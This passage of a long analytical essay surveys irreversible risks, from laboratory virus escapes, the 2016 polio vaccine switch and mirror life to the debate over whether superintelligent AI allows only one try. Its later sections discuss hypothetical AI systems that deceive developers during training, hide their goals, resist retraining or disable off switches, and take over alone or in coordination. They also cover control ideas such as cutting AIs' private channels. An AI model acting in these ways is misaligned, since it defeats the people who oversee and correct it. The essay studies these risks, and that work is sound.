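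Too many laboratories held the virus, whatever route the infection had taken. Over the next few years most of them destroyed their stocks or handed them over, and officially only one laboratory in the United States and one in Russia still hold it. In 2014 a worker clearing a storeroom near Washington found six forgotten vials from the 1950s. SARS also escaped from laboratories in 2003 and 2004, when researchers in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing became infected at work. The Beijing accident led to nine cases and one death. Each of these outbreaks was small enough for health workers to find everyone involved.

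### Releases that nobody could take back

In 1977 an H1N1 influenza virus spread through China and the Soviet Union and then around the world. H1N1 had disappeared from people twenty years earlier. Influenza accumulates copying errors at a fairly steady rate, so a virus that had been passing between people or animals since then should have changed a good deal. This one was almost identical to strains from about 1950, as if it had been stored frozen.

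A laboratory accident could explain this, or a trial of a live vaccine that had not been weakened enough. No institution has admitted to either, so the people who might have corrected the fault could not be sure what it was. The disease was mostly mild, partly because people over about 26 had been exposed to similar viruses in childhood and were still immune. The virus's descendants circulated until 2009, when another H1N1 virus displaced them.

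In 1995, Australian government scientists were testing a rabbit calicivirus in quarantine pens on Wardang Island, off South Australia. The government wanted to use the virus against rabbits, which had devastated farmland and native plants since the nineteenth century. That spring the virus escaped from the pens, perhaps on flies. The scientists tried to contain it on the island by killing the rabbits around the pens, but by October it was killing rabbits on the mainland. Within months it had spread over a vast area, and in 1996 the authorities stopped trying to contain it and released it deliberately.

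In some dry districts the virus killed more than nine rabbits in ten. In 1997, New Zealand farmers were impressed enough to smuggle it into the country after their government refused permission. No one has found that it harmed people or Australia's native animals. The pens did not contain the virus, and it failed the recall test completely, but many Australians welcomed the result.

### The vaccine that went on spreading

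Health authorities spent years planning the recall of one type of oral polio vaccine. The drops contain weakened live polioviruses of three types. The vaccine has prevented millions of cases of paralysis, but the weakened virus multiplies in the child's gut and can infect other people. Where many people lack immunity, it may keep circulating, and as it mutates it can regain the ability to paralyse.

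By 2016 the oral vaccine had become the only source of type 2 polio, since nobody had found the natural virus after 1999. *Cessation of Trivalent Oral Poliovirus Vaccine and Introduction of Inactivated Poliovirus Vaccine* reports 721 cases from circulating vaccine viruses between 2006 and 2016, more than 94 per cent of them type 2. So over two weeks in April 2016, 155 countries and territories replaced the old vaccine with an oral version that contained only types 1 and 3. They also had to offer at least one dose of an injected vaccine, which contains no live virus.

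Molodecky and Sutter (2024), in *Evaluation of the 2016 switch from tOPV to bOPV*, call the withdrawal of the trivalent oral polio vaccine the largest recall of a medicinal product at the time. The recall of the vials went well, although some leftover stock may have started at least one outbreak. But the virus from earlier doses was already in people, and the number of children who had never had any protection against type 2 grew each month.

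For two years the results looked promising. Pakistan and Syria stopped their outbreaks quickly with several large rounds of vaccination, but Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of the Congo did not. Cases rose from 84 in seven countries in the third year after the switch to 544 in 21 countries in the fourth, and to more than a thousand in the fifth. By 2024 the virus had paralysed over 3,300 children, about ten times as many as in the six years before the withdrawal, and the response had cost more than $1.8 billion.

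Type 2 polio is hard to detect because it paralyses only about one in 2,000 of the people it infects. By the time a doctor sees the first paralysed child, the virus may have spread for months through people who never felt ill. Slow responses made this worse. In the fourth year, the next vaccination round came more than three months after 44 per cent of detections, and a similar share of detections were outside the area that vaccinators had covered.

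The main tool for stopping an outbreak was more live type 2 vaccine, which could start another one. In the Congo, investigators identified 26 separate vaccine-derived strains in eight years, and 22 came from vaccine used inside the country. Health workers stopped about 70 per cent of them. Nigeria stopped a larger share, 12 of 14, but one of the other two caused more than 760 cases in 15 countries. As with the ten introductions at R = 1.5, a recall can fail even if only one strain escapes.

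Molodecky and Sutter concluded that "the switch was a failure" and mainly blamed the slow, narrow response to outbreaks and the leaders' inability to see how serious the problem was. They thought the result would have been very different if Nigeria and the Congo had stopped their first outbreaks. That is plausible but uncertain. Pakistan had kept experienced vaccination teams because it still had natural polio, yet when type 2 returned there and in Afghanistan in 2019, stopping it took two years.

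The verdict had changed a good deal. Sutter had earlier praised the same operation, in *Study shows "the switch" was a success*, for getting so many countries to change vaccines on time. The later evaluation, which he co-wrote, judged it by whether transmission stopped. An April 2024 draft, which the Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI, 2024) posted for comment, had used the words "unqualified failure".

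The partnership accepted that there had been shortcomings. In GPEI's *OPV Cessation* it pointed out that immunity in some places had been lower than expected and that vaccine had been scarce. It also described cases as still declining in 2024, but the final count of type 2 cases rose from 396 in 2023 to 448 in 2024 (WHO, 2026). There were 228 in 2025 and 80 in 2026 up to 11 August. That is an improvement, but before the switch there were fewer than 80 in a whole year. Sewage samples from Britain and Australia contained the virus in 2026, ten years after the recall. WHO's *Statement of the Forty-fourth Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) gives 2028 as the target for stopping the outbreaks.

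Polio workers have learned from the failure, though it did serious harm. Since 2021 they have had a new type 2 vaccine that is less likely to start outbreaks. The evaluation recommended ending every persistent outbreak before withdrawing the remaining drops, and then withdrawing them region by region, starting where the risk is lowest. It also recommended having a group of critics prepare an alternative plan, and agreeing in advance on what would count as failure. A second failure would be worse, since type 1 paralyses about ten times as many of the people it infects as type 2 does.

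### What the survivors changed

Every epidemic so far, including the plagues that Bostrom discussed, has left survivors who could learn from it, and they did not always need to know the cause. In 1377 the port of Ragusa, now Dubrovnik, made travellers from plague areas wait a month outside the city, five centuries before anyone identified the bacterium that causes plague. The wait helped because it gave symptoms time to appear.

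After SARS, governments rewrote the international rules on reporting outbreaks. After MERS, a related disease, spread through South Korea's hospitals in 2015, the country changed its law so that laboratories could use new tests quickly in an emergency. In early 2020, it had a COVID-19 test in use within weeks. Survivors also carry immunity, which protected many older people in 1977 without any planning.

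A lesson from one disease may still work poorly for the next. Isolating people with symptoms had been enough to contain SARS, and some officials relied on it for too long against COVID-19 in 2020, when many infections were coming from people without symptoms.

### A pause before anything had gone wrong

In the 1970s biologists tried to learn about a danger before it hurt anyone. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to join genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to other DNA and put the result into gut bacteria. In 1971 a colleague called to object, and Berg postponed the experiment. Within two years other researchers had found an easy way to join almost any pieces of DNA.

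In July 1974 a committee under Berg asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until the hazards were better understood. One kind could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other used genes from animal viruses. About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. According to Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), they voted to end the pause but impose safeguards, with only four or five against. One objector was James Watson, who had signed the original appeal but now thought the restrictions unjustified.

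Work thought to be riskier required more secure laboratories, and some experiments remained off limits. The biologist Sydney Brenner also promoted the use of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. This would keep R below 1 after an escape, so the escaped bacteria would die out on their own.

But the scientists faced the problem Häfele had called hypotheticality. Fredrickson observed that the experiments they had put off were the ones needed to provide the answers. Some evidence came from an old mistake, the contamination of polio vaccine with SV40 in the late 1950s. By 1973, the available records of several million recipients showed no change in cancer rates. The rest came from work with weakened strains under the new rules. Experts meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 concluded that the standard laboratory strain was very unlikely to become a dangerous gut germ.

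The US National Institutes of Health substantially relaxed its rules at the end of 1978, two years after Chargaff had warned that nobody could recall a new form of life. None of the feared accidents had happened by 1991. Fredrickson, who had directed the institutes during the dispute, thought it unfair to judge the meeting by that outcome, since nobody there could have known it. We can't tell from the absence of accidents whether the precautions prevented one or there was little to prevent, but it does show that scientists could loosen the rules in steps as they learned. They could do so because they could learn something about a stronger strain from an experiment with a weak one, without putting everyone at risk.

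### Mirror life

On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science* about mirror bacteria, which do not yet exist. They called for a halt to efforts to create them and published a 299-page technical report with their reasons. Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* counted two Nobel laureates among the signatories. Many of the molecules in living things could come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of gloves. Life on Earth uses left-handed building blocks for its proteins and right-handed sugars in its DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout.

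Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might not notice a mirror bacterium or be able to destroy it. The difference in shape would also protect it from most of the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. In a passage IFLScience quoted from the technical report, the scientists argued that mirror bacteria would grow as fast as normal ones on nutrients that have no handedness. A mirror bacterium might keep its R above 1 in soil, water, plants and animals at once, leaving no single place to stop it.

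The scientists considered whether people could release mirror viruses to kill the mirror bacteria. The viruses might limit how large the bacterial population could grow, but according to the report, which Micah Hanks quoted in The Debrief, they had "little realistic prospect of averting these large and irreversible harms". Viruses that infect bacteria seldom kill all of them. Ruslan Medzhitov, a Yale immunologist who co-wrote the report, told the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) that an accidental escape of the bacteria could be devastating for the entire world.

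Most food in nature has the wrong handedness for a mirror bacterium, but nobody knows how much this would slow it down. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* says that usable nutrients are fairly scarce, but that a population without predators might grow anyway, and that engineers could enable it to digest more kinds of food. Researchers can safely study how an immune system reacts to a single mirror protein, because the protein does not multiply. With the whole organism, they face the same difficulty as Häfele's reactor engineers, because they could find out how it fares in a forest only by making it and releasing it.

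Asilomar's approach of proceeding under containment and relaxing the rules later is therefore less attractive here. If the warning is right, containment would have to work every time, and people could not learn enough from a leak to undo it. In February 2025, at a meeting for Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary, nearly 100 experts signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. The Spanish environmental news site ECOticias reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee has also recommended a worldwide moratorium.

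Most of the remaining disagreement is about how early to stop research that could lead to a mirror cell. Mirror molecules break down slowly in the body, which could make them useful as drugs, and a policy brief from the United Nations' scientific advisers, published by UNU, rates their risks as low. But the same research could supply parts for a mirror cell. In a February Q&A, WHO (2026) noted that some scientists would draw the line at a mirror ribosome, the machine that builds a cell's proteins. Chemists have good reason to want one, because it could help them make long mirror proteins for medicine.

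Mirror life was still hypothetical as of mid-2026, according to *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026). The 2024 warning judged that making it was probably more than a decade away. The scientists who wrote it knew of nobody still trying, although some of them had once worked towards mirror life themselves. Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary promises from scientists and their funders. Regulating the technologies that would make a mirror bacterium possible would need more discussion, because they have other uses.

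## The case that advanced AI allows only one try

Biologists could test gene-splicing on weakened bacteria, but they have no safe way to test a mirror bacterium in the wild. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think advanced AI is more like the mirror bacterium. They expect companies to keep developing AI until someone builds a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. They argue that people will get only one try at making it safe.

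Both men work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation in California. Yudkowsky set out the argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022), which lists his reasons for expecting artificial general intelligence (AGI) to kill everyone. The two men developed it in chapter 10 of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), for which MIRI assembled an online supplement. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, Yudkowsky returned to the argument and complained that other AI researchers kept answering a different one.

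### The argument in four premises

1. Some AI system, or group of systems, will be able to kill or disempower everyone if it tries.
2. People can afford to fail a test only with AI that cannot yet do this.
3. The conditions before and after AI gains this ability differ in ways that matter, so a safety method that worked before may fail afterwards.
4. If it fails afterwards, nobody will be in a position to correct it.

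If all four are true, the first use of a safety method on a dangerous system is a critical try. Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI Ruin* that people can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems beforehand, but he expects it to be too little.

He expects such a powerful system partly because human ability is not an upper limit. AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, surpassed everything people knew about the game in about a day. He also thinks a sufficiently capable system could kill everyone without an army, by recruiting people over the internet to help build deadly microscopic machines. Those people would not have to know they were working for an AI. That route is speculative, but the argument requires only that one route exist. Even a critical review, The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, granted that a superintelligence with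 long-term plans and no particular wish for people to live happily could probably kill us.

Nobody can safely test whether a system would kill everyone if it could, because a system that failed the test would kill everyone. Training has the same problem. Developers train an AI system by running it, scoring its output and adjusting it to score better. This method fails when the output kills or fools the people scoring it. Developers therefore have to train the system while it is too weak to be dangerous and hope that its good behaviour lasts as it becomes more powerful. Yudkowsky compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion.

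Most of the dispute is about how much the conditions would change. One change is what the system could gain by misbehaving. A misaligned system, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, has reason to behave well while they can still catch and retrain it, but loses that reason once it can defeat them. *A Closer Look at Before And After*, a page of MIRI's supplement, describes making a co-worker, Bob, the mock dictator of a town to find out whether he should run the country. Bob may behave well in the town because the residents can still beat him up and refuse him the job, which they couldn't do if he commanded a real army.

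Some faults may also appear only in more capable systems. One is deliberately behaving well to deceive the developers. Lacking better information, Yudkowsky supposes that this fault appears about halfway through the sequence of problems, so about half of the problems would first appear in systems that might already be hiding things. He also expects many safeguards to fail at once if ability grows quickly, and gives human evolution as an example. Natural selection favoured desires that led people to leave descendants, and for tens of thousands of years those desires mostly had that effect. Then people quickly invented many technologies, including contraception, and the connection between those desires and leaving descendants weakened.

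Researchers could try to provoke the later problems early, in a laboratory. Yudkowsky agrees that this would help if they foresaw all the dangerous ones, reproduced them, and found solutions that still worked on a stronger system. Researchers might also examine a system's internal workings to predict what it would do with a real chance to take over. But the prediction would depend on a theory of how the system's thinking changes as it grows more capable, and nobody could test that theory until the system had such a chance.

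*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) supports part of this with a mathematical model in which catastrophe remains possible under a wide class of alignment tests (tests of whether a system has the goals its developers intended). The result doesn't show how likely a catastrophe is, because that depends on how likely the system is to end up with each possible set of goals, which the model leaves open. The critical post *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* identifies the same step as the core of the case. Developers will train AI on tasks they can easily grade, in situations where it can't cause a disaster, and will then have to predict how it behaves when it is much more powerful and has many more options. The post argues that the case is much weaker than Yudkowsky and Soares claim.

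A failure could be permanent even if it didn't kill everyone. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) warns that developers may not be able to solve the problem by trial and error, because losing control of AI more powerful than ourselves would be irreversible. It recommends tracking how hard current faults are to fix, so that the project can stop in time if the signs are bad. This plan works only if the faults in weaker systems provide a usable warning.

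Yudkowsky's standard for success is lower than his tone suggests. He would accept a powerful AGI with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He also thinks the problem could be solved, since researchers with a hundred years and unlimited retries would find out which ideas worked. But he expects weaker developers to catch up with the leader within a few years, so one careful company could not make everyone safe by stopping at a harmless system. In most new fields, some people fail early and become veterans who warn the next generation. He points out that this cannot happen if the first serious failure kills everyone.

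### Two spacecraft

*Irretrievability* explains the argument with three failures, two of them in space. NASA's Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years when its battery began to weaken. Its engineers had designed it to accept new software by radio in case of trouble. On 11 November 1982 they sent an update to protect the battery, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive a correction, and the engineers never regained contact.

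The example shows that a repair channel can fix almost any fault except one in the channel itself. AI developers expect to retrain a faulty system or switch it off. But if the fault is that the system resists retraining or has disabled the off switch, they have lost their means of repair.

NASA launched Mars Observer in September 1992, at a cost of $813 million, and lost contact with it 330 days later, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that a valve leaked fuel and oxidiser vapour, which built up in the feed lines over eleven months without gravity and exploded when the engine restarted. On the ground, engineers could put a probe in a vacuum chamber or spin it in a centrifuge, but they could not reproduce eleven months of weightless flight. They knew the physics very well, and Yudkowsky credits that knowledge with getting the probe as far as it went.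 Former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, reviewing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, made a similar point about the Mars Polar Lander, because engineers can only approximate the Martian atmosphere until a craft enters it.

These failures show how a careful project can go wrong, but not how often. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety at OpenAI, objected in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* that the book describes reactor and spacecraft accidents but never the reactors and missions that succeeded.

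A former aerospace engineer who commented on *Irretrievability* gave more useful figures for cubesats, very small satellites that universities often build from standard parts. Until about 2009, roughly half of them either never made contact after launch or went silent within days. The share later fell to about a fifth. The engineer thought this was mostly because a few serious companies were launching many copies of one design and other builders could buy parts that had already flown. On this account, much of the improvement came from being able to try again.

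### The Maginot Line

Yudkowsky's third example is the chain of forts that France began building in 1929 to keep Germany from winning quickly before the French army could move up. The forts had underground railways and air conditioning. The French defended the Ardennes forest more lightly because they expected a German army to need at least three days to cross it, and probably a week. In May 1940 the Germans crossed it faster than that, protected by aircraft, and France fell.

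He argues that France had learned from one war, but not well enough for the next, and could not go back to 1929 and extend the forts. He also imagines a French official insisting that the army will get plenty of tries, since soldiers clash many times in a war and losing one soldier does not defeat a country. The official is right about the clashes, but France could lose the war only once. Similarly, a shoe company can redesign its shoe many times before its money runs out, but most founders get only one try at making the company succeed.

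One commenter, citing the historian Bret Devereaux and Reddit's AskHistorians forum, objected that this repeats a popular misunderstanding. French planners mainly wanted to avoid another war of attrition along the whole border. The forts were meant to make the Germans concentrate their forces and meet the French army in one decisive battle, preferably in Belgium. The commenter thought the forts had succeeded, and most of that battle did take place in Belgium. France lost because its field army lost the battle. It had also misjudged the consequences of defeat, expecting to give up some colonies and money rather than have Paris occupied. Even so, by the commenter's count, France suffered less than half as many casualties as in the First World War.

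A commenter pointed out that French war games had shown the danger in the Ardennes and that the high command had dismissed it. This weakens the essay's claim that France had prepared for the wrong war, but it doesn't defeat the essay, as the commenter agreed. France is also an awkward example of irreversible failure, since it regained its independence in 1944 because other countries had kept fighting. After each of the three failures, people outside it could still learn from it, as Yudkowsky acknowledges for Mars Observer.

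Another commenter noted that Germany, too, had only one try at its plan in 1940, and the plan worked. Having only one try therefore doesn't determine the odds of success, which also depend on how hard the task is and how closely the tests resemble the real thing. Yudkowsky is pessimistic on both counts. He writes that an aerospace engineer asked to design a contagious virus that safely stops ageing would refuse, because nobody has a good enough theory of how such a virus would work. He thinks AI companies should likewise refuse to build a superintelligence, because nobody understands much of what happens inside current systems.

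### Why he and Soares think AI is harder to manage than nuclear weapons

MIRI's *Won't AI differ from all the historical precedents?*, a page of the book's supplement, lists ten ways nuclear weapons are easier to manage than superintelligence. The table sorts them by the test each relates to.

| Nuclear weapons, according to MIRI | Test | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| They do not copy themselves. | Recall | The number to collect does not grow by itself. |
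| They are hard to reproduce. Making one in a laboratory does not let anyone deploy 100,000 a week later. | Recall | There are fewer to find. |
| They make no plans of their own, and whoever builds one owns it. | Recall | They do not hide or resist. |
| They are not smarter than humanity. | Recall | Nobody has to outwit them. |
| They do not improve themselves. | Both | A plan for recalling them, or a lesson about them, stays up to date for longer. |
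| Most realistic nuclear wars would leave survivors. | Learning | Someone can try again. |
| Scientists understand them fairly well and can estimate a bomb's power in advance. | Learning | People can find the cause of a failure. |
| No investor-backed companies are multiplying the world's stockpile by ten every year. | Learning | There is more time to make corrections. |
| People generally agree that they kill when they go off. | Learning | A failure is hard to explain away. |
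| Leaders and voters take nuclear war seriously and want to avoid it. | Learning | People are willing to act on a warning. |

Some entries are better supported than others. Anyone who has a trained AI model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, can already copy it, but a system smarter than humanity is still hypothetical. The claim about estimating a bomb's power overstates the bomb designers' ability, as Castle Bravo showed. The last three entries describe how companies, governments and voters behave, which could change even if the technology does not.

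MIRI also considers two ways the problem might be easier with AI. People could ask AI systems for help, and engineers who fully understood an AI could choose how it works, whereas nobody can choose the physics of a reactor. MIRI gives little weight to either, because an AI would have to be very capable and already trustworthy to help much, and nobody is close to understanding these systems well enough to make such choices. MIRI mainly contrasts AI with a reactor accident like Chernobyl, after which people elsewhere could learn and do better.

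### Surviving more than one dangerous step

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued in a comment on *Irretrievability* that there will probably be several critical tries, because each generation of AI will help to build a more capable one. With two tries and a one-in-three chance of failure on each, the chance of getting through both is 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9, so failure is more likely than not.

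More generally, let r₁ be the chance of ruin on the first try, r₂ the chance on the second if people survive the first, and so on. The chance of surviving n tries is:

S = (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…(1 − rₙ)

The table starts with a 10 per cent risk on the first try and compares three ways the risk might develop. The 10 per cent is an illustration, since nobody has measured the real figure.

| Risk on try number k | Survive 10 tries | Survive 1,000 tries | Survive for ever |
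|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 35% | practically 0% | 0% |
| 10% divided by k | 74% | 47% | 0% |
| 10% divided by k² | 85% | 84% | 84% |

If people learn nothing between tries, the risk stays at 10 per cent and ruin comes fairly soon. In the second row they keep learning, so the risk falls to 5 per cent on the second try and 1 per cent on the tenth, but ruin is still certain in the end. S can never be larger than e^−(r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ), and the sum in the exponent is a tenth of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …. This series grows without limit because 1/3 + 1/4 is more than a half, as are the next four terms together, the next eight, and so on. S therefore shrinks towards zero.

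If the risk per try falls as 1/k², the risks add up to only about 0.16, however many tries there are. The chance of surviving for ever is then sin(π√0.1)/(π√0.1), or about 84 per cent. Another commenter concluded more generally that if the tries never stop, the risk per try has to shrink faster than 1/k.

But "never" is a strong condition. In the second row, the chance of survival does not drop below half until about the 530th try. The tries might also stop much sooner. Yudkowsky and Kokotajlo both think a sufficiently advanced AI could reliably align its own successors. If so, people would have to survive only a limited number of dangerous steps to reach that point, and the first few risks would matter most. Even in the last row, where learning is fastest, 10 of the 16 percentage points of risk come from the first try, before anyone has experience of a dangerous system.

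### Is every extinction risk a single try?

One commenter asked whether calling the problem "one-shot" adds anything, since extinction is irreversible whatever causes it. An asteroid, extreme global warming or a hostile group of genetically engineered humans would also be one-shot problems. If the term means only that nobody can undo extinction, it is true by definition and gives no reason to worry about AI in particular.

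The best reply was that a try is critical if making it is likely to prevent another. Suppose an asteroid is ten years away. If one mission fails to deflect it, engineers can study what went wrong and send another, so they have several tries before the deadline. But if their only defence were a shield close to the Earth, which they couldn't test until the asteroid arrived, using it would be a critical try. Launching a misaligned superintelligence would also be a critical try, because the system could stop people from launching a better one.

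This answers the objection by identifying a feature that only some extinction risks share. It also shows that the number of tries depends partly on the plan. More missions against an asteroid improve the odds, since only one has to succeed, but rival attempts to build a superintelligence may worsen them, because the first to finish could decide the outcome for everyone, however careful the others were.

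### Does gradual progress give people many tries?

In *A non-review*, Barak argues that Yudkowsky and Soares draw too sharp a line between today's AI and superintelligence. AI has improved very fast but continuously. It has also improved unevenly, so a system may be far better than people at one task and worse at another. He therefore expects no single moment when AI becomes superhuman. He thinks that if a model were inclined to pursue its own goals in secret, people would notice in smaller accidents well before any model could kill everyone. He also expects researchers to keep learning from one model how to handle the next, with better AI to help them. In the book's story, an AI called Sable turns on people after one extra training run of 16 hours on 200,000 chips. Barak doubts that a safety method would work before such a run and fail completely after it.

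A reply to him argued that people can learn from a failure only if someone survives it. However gradual the change, methods that people developed while failures were survivable must still work once a failure would kill everyone. In *Irretrievability*, Yudkowsky compares this to the German invasion of France. The German battalions crossed the border one after another, but France had no time to study the first and rebuild its forts before the next arrived. He makes a similar objection to the hope that several superintelligences would keep one another in check, which is that nobody could try a different plan if this one failed.

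Small steps help only if people can learn from each step how dangerous the next will be. Another commenter on the essay illustrated this with the fear that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Testing a bomb a tenth as powerful, and then one a fifth as powerful, would not show that the full-sized one was safe. Before the Trinity test, physicists relied on a calculation, and there is no comparable calculation for AI.

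Barak's critics also raised a harder case, in which AI systems learn to hide their goals at one level of ability but become able to take over only at a much higher one. Researchers could then catch and study only the clumsy deceivers below the first level, but their methods would have to work on the skilled ones above the second. Barak did not expect a model to hide its goals and wait for a later generation to act on them. He thought the tendency to hide goals would change gradually from one model to the next, and that people could see the change.

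The first reply to Barak is right that gradual progress does not remove the untested step, but it doesn't show how large the step is. Barak accepts that if AI systems ran much of the world's infrastructure and all turned malicious at once, they could do damage up to and including human extinction. Paul Christiano and Joe Carlsmith, who both replied to *AGI Ruin*, expect people to learn a good deal from earlier failures that do not kill everyone. Several researchers who commented on *Irretrievability* thought the remaining disagreement was about how much of what people learn from weaker systems will still hold for stronger ones, and that Yudkowsky's historical examples could not settle it.

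## The case that most of the learning can come before the decisive moment

Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's research on aligning language models, agrees with Yudkowsky that people will have to succeed on the first critical try, but he thinks they can prepare for it. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to *AGI Ruin*, he complained that Yudkowsky often switched between claiming that people have to get alignment right on that try and claiming that they can learn nothing about alignment from experiments and failures before it.

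A surgeon who invents an operation gets one try with her first patient, but she can practise on models and on easier operations beforehand. Christiano thought AI researchers could prepare in much the same way. In 2022 they already had small-scale models of alignment failures, unanswered theoretical questions, and unmet standards for understanding the inside of an AI system. They could work on all of these by ordinary trial and error.

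Christiano was less confident that anything would make them do it. Engineers usually fix a fault because their product doesn't work until they do. But companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so they can press on until it is too late. He concluded that this makes the institutional problem vastly harder but has a much smaller effect on the scientific one.

Sam Marks, then a mathematics graduate student moving into AI safety, had privately written a similar list of objections to Yudkowsky, but disagreed with Christiano here. He thought many products might depend on solving alignment problems, since nobody can use a smart power grid that keeps doing unsafe things. But this commercial incentive applies only to faults that customers notice. It gives a company reason to fix a grid controller that causes blackouts, but not one that behaves well only until it gets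 a chance to misbehave.

### Catching clumsy deceivers first

Marks also expected AI systems to start trying to deceive people before they could do it well, as children do. The systems' clumsy attempts would give researchers some chances to test methods of detecting and correcting deception.

Yudkowsky argued that once systems can deceive their developers, the developers may not see the problems that come later. Christiano replied that researchers can study deception in advance. In his view, if they solve it, they can study the later problems in the open, and if they don't, everyone dies and the later problems don't matter. He concluded that the hidden problems hardly change the overall chance of success. But he treats deception as either solved or unsolved. A method that catches most deceptive systems could leave researchers too confident in the ones it misses.

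Christiano also doubted that AI systems would hide how capable they were. Developers keep adjusting a system towards impressive results, so training would select against systems that held back. By the time a system could design molecular machines, people would have seen earlier systems do something slightly less impressive. Those earlier results would warn people about a system's abilities, but much less about its goals. Christiano accepted that a sufficiently capable system with almost any goals might perform well in training, because doing so would preserve its influence.

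He also did not expect developers to leap from weak systems to strong ones, since they can keep training a system as its ability increases. He thought this was more like animal breeding than natural selection. If someone bred people for friendliness and willingness to accept correction, he wrote, they would quite likely have both traits across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly people then ran the programme carefully, it might not break down until abilities were far beyond those of current humans. Unlike an AI developer, though, an animal breeder runs no risk that the next generation will seize control.

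Christiano was still worried about the outcome. He thought a takeover could well be an abrupt coup, with no generally accepted warning beforehand. He also expected AI to make the world unrecognisable within years, and possibly months, of having a large effect on it, which would leave little time for the learning he had in mind.

### What makes a try critical

In 2024 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that a "first critical try", one whose failure leaves no chance to learn from it, is worrying only if failure is reasonably likely. Someone who sips from a new bottle of water is making such a try, because she couldn't learn from her mistake if the water contained a deadly poison. She doesn't worry, because bottled water very rarely does. A small experiment near a supervolcano would be a critical try for the whole species if it could somehow set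 off an eruption, but that too might be extremely unlikely. Carlsmith thinks failure may well be reasonably likely with AI.

He also noted that people sometimes get complicated things, such as the Moon landing, right the first time. They do it by working in safer conditions that resemble the real ones closely enough. Two months before Apollo 11 landed, the crew of Apollo 10 flew a lunar module to within about 15 kilometres of the Moon's surface and came back. They had tried almost everything except the last part of the descent.

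Carlsmith thinks the fear about AI is largely that nobody can hold such a rehearsal, perhaps because the systems would work against any attempt to discover their motives. That claim needs its own argument, because it doesn't follow from the fact that a failure would be irreversible. People can also still learn from failures short of catastrophe, including takeover attempts that they catch.

He equated the first critical try with the first time AI gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it could disempower humanity if it tried. Until then, people are safe because AI cannot defeat them, but afterwards their safety depends on AI choosing not to. People may not know when AI gains this advantage.

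### Four kinds of decisive advantage

Carlsmith then considered three possible holders of this advantage: a single AI, several AIs that can coordinate, or several that seek power separately but close enough together in time to overwhelm people. He divided the last case by the length of time over which the separate attempts occur.

| Who has the advantage | Example | What must go wrong for disaster | Can people avoid it altogether? |
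|---|---|---|---|
| One AI alone | An AI copies and improves itself until nobody can stop it. | That AI tries to take over. | Possibly, and Carlsmith thinks they should aim to. |
| AIs that coordinate | The AIs that defend networks, run weapons and supervise other AIs turn on people together. | All of them try to take over, and they coordinate. | This is harder. He thinks the advantage will probably arise if development continues. |
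| AIs acting separately over a short period | During a war, several AIs each seize computers within a few days. | All of them seek power in that period, with or without an agreement. | This is harder still. |
| AIs acting separately over a long period | One AI escapes in one country and another escapes elsewhere months later, while people fail to contain either. | All of them seek power over the longer period, and people don't correct the early cases in time. | This is easier than over a short period, because people have longer to respond. |

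The rest of the world has to stay strong enough to keep any single AI from gaining the advantage. This could work if many people and organisations had powerful AI and defences kept improving, but it could fail if one system started far ahead, or improved and copied itself too quickly for others to keep up.

But the rest of the world may need AI to resist. A company might need a superintelligent program to keep out a superintelligent hacker, and an army might need AI to face another army that had it. No one could then take over alone, but the AIs together might be able to.

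Carlsmith suggested several ways to depend on them less. Some protection could come from AI that doesn't pursue goals of its own, from tools whose workings people can check, or from technologies that make defence easier than attack. People could also deny AIs private channels for making plans. He thought this might work for systems somewhat more capable than people, but doubted it would for highly superintelligent ones whose dealings people could not follow.

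Spreading power among several AIs helps most if they are unlikely to fail together. Suppose a disaster would require five AIs to all turn on people, and each has a 10 per cent chance of doing so. If they fail independently, the chance that all five turn is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. But if the five are copies of one model with the same fault, that chance could be close to 10 per cent, and adding more copies would do little to reduce it.

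AIs could also act at about the same time without a shared fault or a plan, so cutting off communication between them would not remove this danger. A war or a natural disaster might give them all a better chance of success. An attempt by one could prompt others to join, either because they expected a share of the gains or because they feared that people would become more vigilant after stopping the first.

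Carlsmith observed that something similar is already true of people. No one could take over the world alone, but some groups could perhaps seize a country if all their members acted together. He asked how much our confidence that they won't do so depends on their good intentions and how much on other obstacles, and whether those obstacles would also hold back AIs.

His four cases differ greatly in how much time they leave for learning. If a second AI escapes six months after the first, people may have regained control and fixed the weakness by then, but they probably won't have if it escapes only a few days later. If a single AI can defeat everyone, there is no time to learn once it acts.

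### A world that has changed by then

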